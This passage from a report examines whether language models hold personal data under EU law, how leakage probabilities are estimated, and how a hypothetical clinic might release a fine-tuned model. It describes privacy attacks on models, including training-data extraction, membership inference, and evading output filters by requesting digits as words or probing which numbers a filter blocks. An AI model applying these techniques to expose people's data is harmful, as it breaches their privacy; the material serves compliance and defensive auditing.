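Other scholars hold that language models are generally personal data. Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in 2018 that a model could count as personal data if attackers can reconstruct its training data or detect who was in it. Nolte, Finck and Meding argued in 2025 that large language models typically fall under data protection law even if they memorise only a small amount of personal data. The campaign group noyb takes a similar position in practice. In its complaint about the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, it asked the authority to order changes to the model as well as deletion of the output.

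The best argument for this view concerns famous people. If a chatbot can state where a well-known politician was born, it learned this from text about that politician, and public facts about a person are still personal data. Nobody can separate the weights that hold such facts from the rest, so the whole model would count as personal data. Critics object that everyone who holds a copy of the weights would then owe duties to millions of people they can't contact. The GDPR excuses some disproportionate efforts to inform people, but the EDPB reads that exception strictly. The objection is a good reason to adapt the duties to what companies can do, but it doesn't show that the model contains no personal data.

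### The test in Opinion 28/2024

The EDPB took a position between these two. Ireland's authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The board answered in December 2024 that it is not, and that authorities must decide case by case. It said that encoding information as weights is not enough to make it anonymous, because information can relate to a person even if only software can reveal the connection. It also said that some models cannot be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a person's voice, or one designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training.

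For all other models, paragraph 43 sets the test. Two likelihoods must both be "insignificant" for any person whose data the developer used in training:

- the likelihood that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

The test covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Under paragraph 41, these depend on the training data and method, who can access the model, what other information they could obtain, how much time and money that would take, and what technology is available. A published model therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's employees can use.

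The opinion requires the test to hold for everyone and describes the attacker in general terms. It doesn't specify the number of attempts or whether to subtract what someone could have guessed without the model, and a leakage probability depends on both. Two companies could therefore report very different figures for the same model and both claim to have followed the opinion.

The word "insignificant" comes from *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment of the Court of Justice about German government websites that stored their visitors' IP addresses. The court asked whether a website operator could identify a visitor with the internet provider's help. It held that a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant in practice. The court was considering the effort required rather than how often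 a random process produces a certain result.

A leakage probability can be converted into the effort an attacker would need. Suppose each query costs a tenth of a cent and the attacker wants a 95% chance of getting Marta's number.

| Chance per query | Queries needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 299 | $0.30 |
| One in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $30 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | $3,000 |
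| One in a billion | about 3 billion | $3 million |

Even when the chance per query is one in 10,000, $30 is hardly a disproportionate cost for a stalker seeking Marta's number. The cost could be lower for someone who has the model's weights and can search them systematically, as Cooper and colleagues did. But if ordinary users send ten such queries about Marta in a year, the chance that any of them accidentally sees her number is about 0.1%. The opinion covers both deliberate extraction and accidental disclosure, so a company needs a figure for each.

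Paragraph 38 appears stricter than paragraph 43. Under paragraph 38, authorities should check for sufficient evidence that no output obtained with reasonable means relates to the people in the training data. A general-purpose chatbot trained on the web would almost certainly fail this check, because it can answer questions about politicians and athletes. The developer could block such answers, but the EDPB notes that output filters might not prevent direct extraction from the weights. For these chatbots, the EDPB's test probably leads to the same result as the view that language models generally are personal data.

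The answer is less obvious for specialised models, such as one that a hospital wants to share. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) base an audit for such models on the opinion. They assume an attacker who knows all the documents used for fine-tuning. Besides names and phone numbers, they look for words that appear in only one patient's records, because even a word like "vertebra" can then single the patient out. The audit covers only the fine-tuning data, but a model can also leak what it memorised in pretraining.

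The opinion puts the burden of proof on the developer. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective steps to make the model anonymous, it may find that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance. Paragraph 58 lists what the documents should ideally include, such as metrics on the likelihood of re-identification, the ratio of training data to parameters, and reports on who tested the model, when and how. Under paragraph 55, a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. The developer must therefore show that the likelihood is insignificant even though the opinion states no threshold and tests can't rule out a better attack.

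### Anonymous for one company and personal for another

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice considered whether the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the agency had not told the shareholders and creditors that it would share their comments with Deloitte.

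The court held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But the SRB could identify the people who commented when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them who would receive the data, even if Deloitte could not identify them.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft adopted in July 2026, builds on this judgment. The board now asks for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous and assesses the likelihood of identification separately for each relevant organisation or person. The board accepts that this likelihood doesn't have to be zero. A model could therefore be anonymous for a customer who can send only a few restricted queries, but not for the developer, who has the weights and the training data.

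This approach does little for a developer that wants to publish the weights. Under the draft, if the developer is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify people in it, the data is personal for both of them. The board's list of people to consider includes neighbours, rogue employees, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals, though not all of them matter in every case. If the neighbours of the under-15s goalkeeper can use the chatbot, the developer has to consider what they would learn from it.

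In the draft, the board also gives little weight to several common reassurances. Terms of service that forbid extraction attacks don't count as a legal prohibition, because they are only a contract. Even a legal ban may not be enough if there is good evidence that people will ignore it. The board warns against assuming that nobody would be interested in identifying a particular person, since motives change and people can identify someone by accident. It also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and quicker, so the costs in the table above could fall after a model is released.

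An organisation that doesn't want to assess everyone separately can use what the board calls the simplified approach, which ignores differences in people's access and resources. This may lead it to treat anonymous data as personal, but it is less likely to make the opposite mistake.

The draft mentions AI models several times and treats them as data that summarises correlations in the original information. But Brännvall and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify whether to assess the model's weights or its answers. The choice could change the result, because an assessment of the weights could find personal data that an assessment of the answers would miss. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorised passages that it had almost no chance of producing in response to an ordinary query.

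### One exposed person is enough

Under paragraph 36 of the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every individual in it. Protection may vary from person to person above that minimum. If the data about some people is personal and the organisation can't handle it separately, the whole dataset counts as personal data. A developer can't cut Marta's number out of the weights and treat the rest as anonymous, so one exposed person's data can make the whole model count as personal data. An average extraction rate is therefore the wrong number to compare with the legal standard.

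Paragraph 87 adds that an attack can be successful even if it works against only one person. It isn't clear how this applies when the attacker doesn't care who that person is. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking each of a million phone numbers, and an attacker asks once about each. The attacker then has a 63% chance of getting at least one number. The wording of paragraph 36 suggests that authorities should look at each person's risk, in which case the model might pass. An authority that looked at the attacker's chance of getting anyone's number would reach the opposite conclusion.

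The board does exclude some lucky successes. In its example, someone uses a dataset to estimate the salaries of a large organisation's employees and gets only one right with any confidence, but has no way of telling which one. The board doesn't consider this attack effective. The same reasoning would rarely help a developer whose model leaks contact details, because an attacker can check whether they are real. When Makhlouf and colleagues attacked GPT-J-6B, only 7.5% of the address-like strings it produced were real addresses from the training data, but a spammer could write to every string.

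The draft also bears on the dispute over whether models reproduce memorised personal data or infer it. Under paragraphs 70 and 71, an inference about a person counts against a dataset only if it relies on that person's data and could affect their rights or interests. An inference from general knowledge or facts about the population doesn't count. The board prefers that the organisation trace how the inference was made. If that is impossible, the organisation can compare versions of the data made with and without the person's records. For a language model, this means retraining it without everything about Marta, or finding a good substitute for retraining.

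In the invented example of Marta's employer, training on her data raised the chance of getting her patterned email address only from 90% to 92%, but raised the chance of getting her phone number from 0.1% to 2%. Under the draft, the email address would be weak evidence that the model contains Marta's data and the phone number much stronger evidence, even though the email address is 46 times as likely to appear. Both outputs are personal data, so the GDPR still applies to whoever obtains or uses them.

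This makes the draft more favourable to developers than the 2024 opinion, which warned that people may extract personal data that a model has merely inferred. But the draft leaves some room for argument, because a company's naming pattern isn't general knowledge, and a developer would have to persuade the authority that 1,000 employees are a population at large.

In a footnote, the board explains that what an attacker believes after seeing the data should be "significantly different" from what they could have known without the person's record. The two documents also don't specify how large the difference must be, or whether to measure it in percentage points or as a ratio. The choice of measure matters because Marta's two details differ little in percentage points but greatly as a ratio.

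Membership inference also counts, and the board gives the example of working out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex belongs to a rowing club. A developer therefore needs to show more than that its model is unlikely to reproduce text if it is to cover everything the authorities may ask about.

A model can lose its anonymous status. Under paragraph 35, if new techniques or newly available information make identification likely enough, the data becomes personal again and the organisation is responsible for what it does with the data from then on. The board recommends regular reassessment, but a developer that has already published its weights can't withdraw them if a reassessment finds that the model is no longer anonymous.

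### A draft and a stalled reform

These rules are still a draft, on which the EDPB invited comments until 30 October 2026. In November, Brännvall and colleagues were still working from the consultation version and noted that it might change. They leave it to lawyers to decide how small a risk must be to count as insignificant.

The European Commission had proposed answering part of the question in the GDPR itself. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law from November 2025, information would not have been personal data for an organisation with no realistic means of identifying the person, and would not have become so merely because a later recipient could identify them. This would have helped companies that pass on models they didn't train. It conflicts with the EDPB's draft, under which a recipient's ability to identify someone can make the data personal for the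 sender.

The Commission said the change would reflect the Court of Justice's decisions. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, disagreed and warned that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports. Member states' governments removed the new definition from a draft that leaked in February 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the definition was still absent from a compromise text in May. It was also absent from the position the governments agreed in October.

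The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy, which the campaign group noyb analysed in its *Ranking* (2026). In December, the Swedish business federation reported that divisions within the EPP, the largest political group, had paused the Parliament's negotiations (Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*).

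Even if the proposed definition is never reinstated, *EDPS v SRB* still stands, so information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The rest of the package could make it easier for a developer to admit that its model contains personal data. According to White, the governments' position would allow developers to use sensitive data for AI training with new safeguards, and would clarify the legal grounds for training on personal data.

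### Numbers from health data

Regulators of health data have more experience deciding how much risk of identification is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency publishes clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. If a company measures the risk that readers could identify patients in such a report, the agency recommends a maximum of 0.09, or roughly one in eleven. If at least eleven people share the same combination of age, sex, country and other recognisable details, someone looking for one of them has at most a one-in-eleven chance of picking the right record.

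The US health privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital share records without patients' permission if it removes 18 listed types of identifier, or if an expert determines that the risk of an expected recipient identifying someone is "very small". The US health department has declined to define "very small" as a number, because an acceptable risk depends on the data and who receives it.

The UK's data protection authority asks whether the chance of identification is "sufficiently remote", and doesn't give a number either. It suggests imagining a motivated intruder, a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone. The intruder can search the internet, consult public records and ask questions, but has no special technical skills and won't break the law.

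A one-in-eleven chance of identifying a patient in a clinical report is a different risk from a one-in-eleven chance of a model leaking a phone number. The clinical report already shows the details, and the uncertainty is about whose they are, whereas Marta's attacker knows who she is and wants the details. This difference weakens the best argument for applying the 0.09 to models, which is that an EU agency already treats it as compatible with anonymity.

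A language model can also give a new answer each time it is queried, while a published table stays the same. A reader of the table usually can't check which of the eleven records is the right one, but an attacker querying a model can test a phone number by calling it. With a 9% chance per query, eight queries give a better than even chance of success, and 25 give a 90% chance. To keep the total chance at 9%, the chance per query has to fall as the number of queries rises.

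| Queries the attacker can make | Highest chance per query |
|---|---|
| 1 | one in 11 |
| 100 | about one in 1,060 |
| 10,000 | about one in 106,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about one in 10.6 million |

A regulator that adopted 0.09 would therefore also have to choose a number of queries, and downloadable weights have no natural query limit.

The method behind the 0.09 can't be applied to a language model either. An analyst can count how many patients in a table share the same details, but a model has no rows to count. Boutet and colleagues come close to this method by training the model to predict only words that occur in at least two patients' records. That doesn't mean an attacker has a 50% chance of identifying a patient, because a combination of words may describe only one patient although each word is common. Even in a table, a group of eleven may not protect a patient's diagnosis. If all eleven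 patients have the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that Marta is in the group knows hers without finding her record.

Some of the practices behind these standards would be more useful for models than the numbers. The 0.09 threshold applies to the most exposed patients rather than the average, as the EDPB's test also requires. HIPAA considers the expected recipient, much as the EDPB assesses each recipient separately. Experts often limit their approval to a fixed period because the risk can grow. The motivated intruder is a useful standard because it describes an attacker precisely enough for two testers to imagine the same person. But an intruder without technical skills is too weak a standard for models with published weights, particularly now that AI agents can supply those skills.

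### What each kind of number can show

None of the four ways of measuring leakage fully answers the legal question.

| Number | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data recovered by an attack | That the model isn't anonymous, if a realistic attack reveals one real person's data and the model learned it from their records | That the risk is insignificant for people whose data the attack didn't recover |
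| Calculated chance of producing a string | How likely a given prompt is to reveal each person's data, and who is most exposed | What other prompts would reveal, or whether the model guessed |
| Differential privacy limit | The most that someone's data can add to the success of any attack, including future ones | That the total risk is small, if the attacker could already guess well |
| Canary result | How well a test detects memorisation, and a lower limit on epsilon | How much the model reveals about a particular real person |

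A developer can run thousands of unsuccessful attacks without proving a claim of anonymity, which one well-documented leak can defeat. A calculated probability comes closest to the wording of paragraph 43, because it gives a likelihood for each person even if nothing has leaked. To compare the likelihood with and without a person's data, the developer also has to calculate a baseline.

Differential privacy fits the comparison best, because it limits the difference between a model trained with someone's data and one trained without it. The EDPB names it in the opinion as an example of an effective technique. Brännvall and colleagues note that the draft guidelines don't mention it. The guarantee is useful for this test only if it covers everything about a person, which VaultGemma's does not.

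Even a guarantee for each person would not give the law a single threshold, because the same epsilon lets someone who already has a strong suspicion learn more. An authority that approved every model with an epsilon of 2 would protect Marta's phone number well and the goalkeeper's diagnosis badly. Before setting a threshold, it would need to decide how much a person with a given amount of prior knowledge may learn.

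## Deciding whether and how to release a model

A developer deciding on a release needs to know how much personal data the model will disclose over months or years of use. That amount depends on the chance of disclosure per query, how many people use the model, what they ask, and whether the developer can still change anything after the release.

### From one query to a year of use

The expected number of disclosures is

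number of queries × share of queries that are relevant × chance of disclosure per relevant query.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million queries a year, and one query in a million could draw out Marta Quill's phone number. If each of those 100 queries has a 1% chance of doing so, the expected number of disclosures is one a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

The share of relevant queries matters as much as the 1%, and companies usually know less about it.

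| Share of queries relevant to Marta | Expected disclosures a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| One in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| One in a million | 1 | 63% |
| One in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The company can't tell which row applies from a small sample of past queries. If it reads a million logged queries and finds none about Marta, the true share could still be three in a million, which would mean three expected disclosures a year. Searching all the logs for her name would give a better estimate.

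The expected number of disclosures is correct even if the queries are related, but the 63% assumes that they are independent. For example, a chatbot that uses greedy sampling might always reveal the number in response to one wording in 100 and never in response to the others. If 100 people each choose a wording at random, the chance of at least one disclosure is 63%. If one person's script sends the same randomly chosen wording 100 times, there is a 1% chance of 100 disclosures and a 99% chance of none.

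A company also has to add up the risks to different people. If 10,000 people are as exposed as Marta, it should expect 10,000 disclosures a year.

### Ordinary users and determined attackers

A stalker can make every query about Marta, whereas only one in a million ordinary queries concerns her. If each of the stalker's queries has a 1% chance of revealing her data, the overall chance reaches the same 63% after 100 queries, which a script can send in a few minutes. The company should base its figure for deliberate attacks on the most revealing prompts the testers can find, since an attacker will look for them too.

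Rate limits slow an attacker down, but less than they appear to. If each query has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 299 queries for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With a limit of ten queries a day, that would take 30 days with one account, but only one day with 30 accounts. Brännvall and colleagues therefore advise that a test may need more queries than a single user is allowed.

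### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

Developers usually test thousands of prompts before releasing a service that will receive millions. The average result can mislead them, because most disclosures may come from a few prompts too rare to appear in the test.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate from a test set how revealing the worst prompts in a much larger set will be. They calculate the chance p that each test prompt produces the unwanted output and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls almost linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to this part of the test results and extend it to estimate the highest scores in the larger set.

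The first two rows of the next table are invented test results, and the others are calculated from the straight line. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces −ln p by a third.

| Number of prompts | Chance of disclosure for the most revealing one |
|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million |
| 1,000 | one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

In a test of 1,000 prompts, no leak probability exceeded one in 10,000, but the forecast for a million prompts is hundreds of times higher. A developer who relied only on that test might have felt safe.

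The method worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. However, the researchers were forecasting behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry, and leaks of personal data may follow a less regular pattern. A single heavily copied email signature could make a leak far more likely than the line predicts. The forecast also assumes that later prompts will resemble the test prompts, so a forecast based on ordinary conversations could not have predicted the attack on ChatGPT that Nasr and colleagues found.

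### Weights or a query service

A company that offers its model as a query service decides who may use it, how often, and what the replies contain. Someone who has the weights faces none of these limits. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting a piece of personal data, an attacker needs about three million queries for a 95% chance of success. With one account limited to 1,000 queries a day, that would take about eight years. With the weights and hardware that can run 100 queries a second, it would take just over eight hours.

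A service provider can also respond when someone discovers a better attack, by tightening the limits, retraining the model or shutting it down, but these measures don't undo past disclosures. Brännvall and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep old answers and later analyse them with a stronger attack or combine them with newly available data. They also treat a retrained model as a new release that needs its own assessment.

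Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall them. CNIL, the French data protection authority, notes that people download open models, adapt them with new data or combine them with other models, and publish the results. One release can therefore lead to many derived models. Sharing weights with a single partner under a contract is less risky, but the developer still can't recall them, and the partner may later obtain information that makes people easier to identify.

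There are still good reasons to publish weights. Outsiders can calculate token probabilities and check the developer's claims, and most of what researchers know about memorisation comes from open models such as Pythia and Llama. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers, so its patients' data never reaches the developer. The case for publishing is strongest when the training data contains little that could hurt anyone, and weakest when the model was fine-tuned on private records.

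The law gives developers another reason to offer a model as a service rather than release it. Under CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the use of a system can fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it contains personal data. Users must have no realistic way to reach or recover the model, and the provider must show through attack tests that the likelihood of extraction from the system is insignificant. CNIL always requires these tests for such a system, but only in most cases for a model on its own. It adds that restricting access to a model doesn't automatically make it anonymous.

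### How far mitigations lower the numbers

Removing duplicates from the training data is among the best-supported ways to reduce leakage. In an early experiment, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used it to cut the rate at which models emitted memorised text to about a tenth of its original level (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*). Later results on repetition suggest that the benefit can be large in fine-tuning too. The table compares results from several experiments, only some of which were designed to test a mitigation.

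| Change | What the researchers measured | Before | After | Could someone with the weights undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 copies of each detail instead of 20 | Emails and phone numbers recovered from LLaMA-3.2-1B (Noor and colleagues) | 94.7% | 16.4% | No |
| Deleting exact copies and retraining | Chosen passages the model could still complete (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues) | 100% | about 40% | No |
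| Also deleting partly overlapping text | The same | 100% | about 1% | No |
| Chat training and training against copying | Book text extractable from Llama 3.1 8B (Liu, Evans and Xiong) | 20% | 0.4% | Possibly, by training it further |
| Also restricting access to token probabilities | The same | 0.4% | 0.03% | Yes |

A developer can't multiply these reductions, because two measures may stop the same leaks. A sixfold reduction and a fiftyfold reduction won't necessarily make a 300-fold one. The only reliable way to find the combined effect is to run the same attack on the model with both measures and with neither.

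Deduplication removes repeated passages, but it can miss personal details that recur in different passages. Software that removes identical emails will leave Marta's number in 20 different emails with the same signature. Removing PII targets the number itself. If a detection program finds 95% of phone numbers, it will miss one of Marta's 20 on average, and the chance that it removes all 20 is 36% if its errors are independent. Leaving one copy is still much better than leaving 20, since Makhlouf and colleagues rarely recovered addresses that occurred only once.

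But the program's errors usually aren't independent. If Marta writes her number in an unusual format, it may miss all 20. It will also miss the sentence about the goalkeeper's epilepsy, which contains nothing that looks like PII. And removing some people's records can make others easier to detect, so the developer has to retest everyone afterwards.

Output filters check replies before the user sees them. In the chatbot example, a filter that catches 99% of accidental disclosures would lower the expected rate from one a year to one in 100 years. It may do little against an attacker, who can ask for the digits as words or with a letter between each pair. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every word-for-word copy of the training data, then got around it by asking for the text in a slightly different style (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a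 False Sense of Privacy*, 2022).

A badly designed filter can create a leak. If it blocks only real phone numbers, an attacker who knows all but the last three digits of Marta's number can ask the chatbot to repeat each of the 1,000 possible numbers and see which one it refuses. Blocking everything that looks like a phone number avoids this but makes the chatbot less useful.

### Where the numbers enter compliance

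If a model isn't anonymous, its developer has to comply with the GDPR, and a leakage probability can help with several of the resulting duties.

Before starting data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, a company analyzes it in a data protection impact assessment. The assessment considers both the likelihood and the severity of harm, but leakage tests help only with likelihood. An assessor could reasonably treat a 0.5% chance of disclosing a child's epilepsy as more serious than a 63% chance of disclosing an office phone number. The assessor should also consider who will receive the information, since a diagnosis may do more harm if an employer learns of it than if a stranger abroad does.

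*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) sets out a method for managing privacy risks in language models. The EDPB commissioned the report at the request of Croatia's data protection authority, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the board's official position. According to the EDPB, the report applies the method to a customer service chatbot, a system that monitors students' progress, and a travel assistant. The law firm MLGTS lists audits, regularly updated risk registers and procedures for handling incidents among its recommendations. A risk register is a good place to record a leakage probability, provided the entry also states the attack, the date and what would trigger a new test. Without the date, readers couldn't tell whether a figure such as 0.1% was measured before the model or the attacks changed.

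Companies can begin this work before they have a finished model. DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervised AI products between 2021 and 2025. The commission is the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies, which can consult it voluntarily while designing a product. It aims to identify significant risks before a product reaches the European market, and reports a large increase in consultations about AI. A company that has test results at this stage can still change the training data, but if it gets them just before launch, it may be able to change only the filters.

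Many developers rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis for training on web data. They must have a legitimate interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's own interests don't outweigh it. The last condition is the balancing test, in which the DPC stresses that children's interests deserve particular attention. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) include measures that limit memorisation and attacks among those that can help a developer pass this test. A developer who can show that deduplication lowered the extraction rate from 5% to 0.2% therefore has a stronger case than one who only says they removed duplicates. The figure doesn't help show necessity, because the extraction rate can be low even if the developer didn't need the personal data.

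A low leakage probability does not make unlawful training lawful. On 4 December 2026, the DPC (2026) said that several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that users let their AI agents access. The DPC considers this a breach of the GDPR and secured commitments from the companies not to do it. It objected to the intrusion itself, so its objection would apply even if the models never reproduced any of the messages.

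The GDPR's security duties continue after release. CNIL recommends that providers regularly recheck their analysis as attacks improve. If someone extracts personal data, the provider must consider whether this is a data breach. It must notify CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk, and must also tell those affected if the risk is high. In serious cases, CNIL can require the provider to retrain or remove the model. But a provider may escape liability if it tested properly, kept good records and could not have foreseen the attack. This gives providers a reason to record their test's detection limit, since a weak test is unlikely to count as a sufficient analysis.

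Buyers need some of the same records. When a supplier claims that the use of its system falls outside the GDPR, CNIL recommends that it share enough documentation for customers to check the claim. A hospital buying a model should ask which version the supplier tested, what the attacker knew, how many queries the test allowed and how exposed the most exposed person was. If the hospital fine-tunes the model, it must run its own tests, because the supplier's figures can't cover patients whose data the supplier never had.

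Britain's regulator set out its expectations for developers of generative models in October 2026. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson finds that they broadly match the EDPB's but differ on documentation and sensitive data. A company that sells in both markets may therefore have to present the same test results in two ways.

### PANAME and PrivacyGuard

Few companies have staff who can turn a research paper into a reliable attack. CNIL's *PANAME*, published on 26 June 2025, announced an 18-month project to build software for them. It says the research is scattered, researchers' code often needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and there is no standard for coding the tests. PEReN, a French government unit that specialises in digital platforms, took on most of the programming. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributed its knowledge of attacks, a research project called IPoP led the scientific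 work, and CNIL supplied the legal framework.

CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited companies and public bodies to try the software. A test can demand a lot of a company. The application form includes questions about whether applicants could provide the model's internal values as well as its answers, and train extra models for the attacks that need them. CNIL also reminded applicants that extracting personal data in a test can itself be processing under the GDPR, so testers should work in a secure environment, restrict access and keep logs.

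CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI released the first version of PANAME, an open-source library, on 7 December 2026 (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* reports that about 30 companies had tried it. The software connects to a model, prepares the data, runs the attacks, calculates the risk and writes a report. It offers membership inference, reconstruction of training data and inference of missing details, with or without access to the model's internals. The partners warn that a negative result can't rule out leakage.

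Meta published *PrivacyGuard* in October 2025. It separates attacks from the analysis of their results, so a tester can apply a new probability threshold without repeating a compute-intensive attack. Its developers tried it on Pythia 12B with 10,000 Enron emails and top-k sampling (k = 40). The leakage rate depended on the threshold. It was 6.8% counting emails that the model had more than a 1% chance per query of completing, but only 1.4% with a threshold of 50%.

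*PrivacyGuard* reports a greedy extraction rate of 4.5%, while Hayes and colleagues found 3.07% for the same model and email collection. With samples of 10,000, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. *PrivacyGuard* suggests that the results depend on how testers select and clean the emails, which the earlier paper did not fully describe. A regulator comparing two companies should therefore require the same data preparation as well as the same software.

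The choice of attack within the software also affects how much leakage an audit finds. On the same image classifiers, one version of the LiRA attack gave a lower bound on epsilon of 2.37, and a version that needs less compute gave 1.11. A company could choose the weaker attack, follow every step correctly and report a bound less than half as high. Shared software makes this easier to spot, because a regulator can rerun the audit with the stronger attack.

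### What developers disclose

According to *PrivacyGuard*, discoverable extraction is the most widely used measure of memorisation in industry. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) and Google's on Gemma 3 (2025) both use it. Google also scanned the text that Gemma 3 had memorised and reported finding no personal information in it. To judge such a result, a buyer needs to know how many passages the scan covered and how often the scanner misses personal data. For example, even a perfect scanner could find nothing in a random sample of 100 memorised passages when 3% of all memorised passages contain personal data.

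Google's canary tests of PaLM 2 and Gemini may have understated leakage, as Panda and colleagues suspected. VaultGemma's report is more informative because it gives epsilon, delta and the unit of privacy along with an extraction result.

These disclosures are useful for comparing a model with its predecessor if the test stays the same, but much less useful for an impact assessment, because most give only an average rate for long passages. A developer could show how exposed the worst cases are by publishing the distribution of the probability of a leak per query, which it can calculate from token probabilities it already has.

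### A clinic chooses how to release its model

A hypothetical clinic wants to fine-tune an open model on messages from 8,000 patients so the model can draft replies. Its managers are deciding whether to keep the model for staff, offer it to other clinics as a query service, or publish the weights. They assume the clinic has a lawful basis for training on health data, which a leakage test cannot establish.

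The clinic clearly needs to test its model, because its project has these warning signs from CNIL's list: identifying details, rare cases, duplicates, personal data in fine-tuning and a model that generates text. CNIL also advises testing fine-tuning data separately from pretraining data. In its example, simple queries to a hospital's model reveal public data from pretraining. The hospital can then either assume that its patients' records are just as easy to extract or try stronger attacks to find out.

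The clinic leaves 500 randomly chosen patients out of the training data and adds 200 invented ones. For each of the 7,500 real patients in the data, it calculates the chance that the model reveals their diagnosis to someone who knows their name. For each of 20 prompts, it adds up the probabilities of ten common wordings of the diagnosis, then keeps the patient's highest total. Calculation is the only practical method here, because showing by sampling that nobody's chance exceeds one in 10,000 would take about 120,000 queries per patient.

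| What the clinic reports | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per query for the most exposed patient | 0.4% | No sampling error, but other prompts or wordings could raise it |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned without that patient | 0.01% | Varies somewhat between training runs |
| Patients with a chance of at least 0.1% | 12 of 7,500 | As in the first row |
| Invented patients whose diagnosis an attack recovers | 160 of 200 | 74% to 85%, if more patients like them are tested |
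| Patients flagged by a membership attack | 4% of those in the data, 1% of those left out | The 1% could be anything from 0.3% to 2.3% |
| Pilot queries relevant to the most exposed patient | 2 of 20,000 | 0.12 to 3.6 per 10,000 |

The baseline shows that nearly all of the 0.4% comes from the patient's own messages. The test with invented patients shows that the attack is sensitive, at least for people whose messages resemble the invented ones. The membership result is less certain because 500 left-out patients are too few to measure the false positive rate precisely.

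The managers then work out the risk to the most exposed patient under each option.

| | Staff only | Query service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 50,000 | 5 million | no limit |
| Chance of at least one accidental disclosure a year | 2% | 87% | unknown |
| Range, given the uncertainty in the pilot | 0.2% to 7% | 21% to over 99% | unknown |
| Time for an attacker to send 748 queries | any misuse appears in the logs | 38 days at 20 queries a day | seconds |

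The 748 queries give an attacker a 95% chance of seeing the right diagnosis. Without the patient's data, the chance would be 7%. The attacker still may not recognise the right diagnosis when it appears, because they can test a phone number by calling it but have no such test for a diagnosis.

Most of the uncertainty about accidental disclosure comes from the pilot, which found only two relevant queries. A longer pilot would reduce that uncertainty with less effort than further work on the model's probabilities. The range for the query service is also too narrow, since staff at other clinics may ask different questions.

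Staff use is defensible if the clinic restricts access and keeps logs, because the chance of a leak is low and any accidental recipient already has a duty of confidentiality. The clinic should still first remove the messages of the 12 most exposed patients, merge repeated text, strip out names, fine-tune again and repeat every test. Suppose the highest chance for any remaining patient is then 0.011%, against a baseline of 0.010%. The query service would have about a 5% chance a year of producing that patient's diagnosis by accident, and nearly all of that chance would remain if the patient had never written to the clinic. The managers could reasonably offer the service to clinics whose identity they have checked, with rate limits and a plan for withdrawing it.

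The new figures don't justify publishing the weights. They cover only 20 prompts and the attacks the clinic knows about, and once the weights were public, the clinic could do nothing if someone found a better attack. Differential privacy would also limit future attacks, but a guarantee with an epsilon of 2 for each patient would still allow the attacker's 7% chance to rise to about 53%. An epsilon of 0.5 would keep it below 12%, but with only 7,500 patients, the noise required might leave the model little better at drafting replies than the open model the clinic started with.
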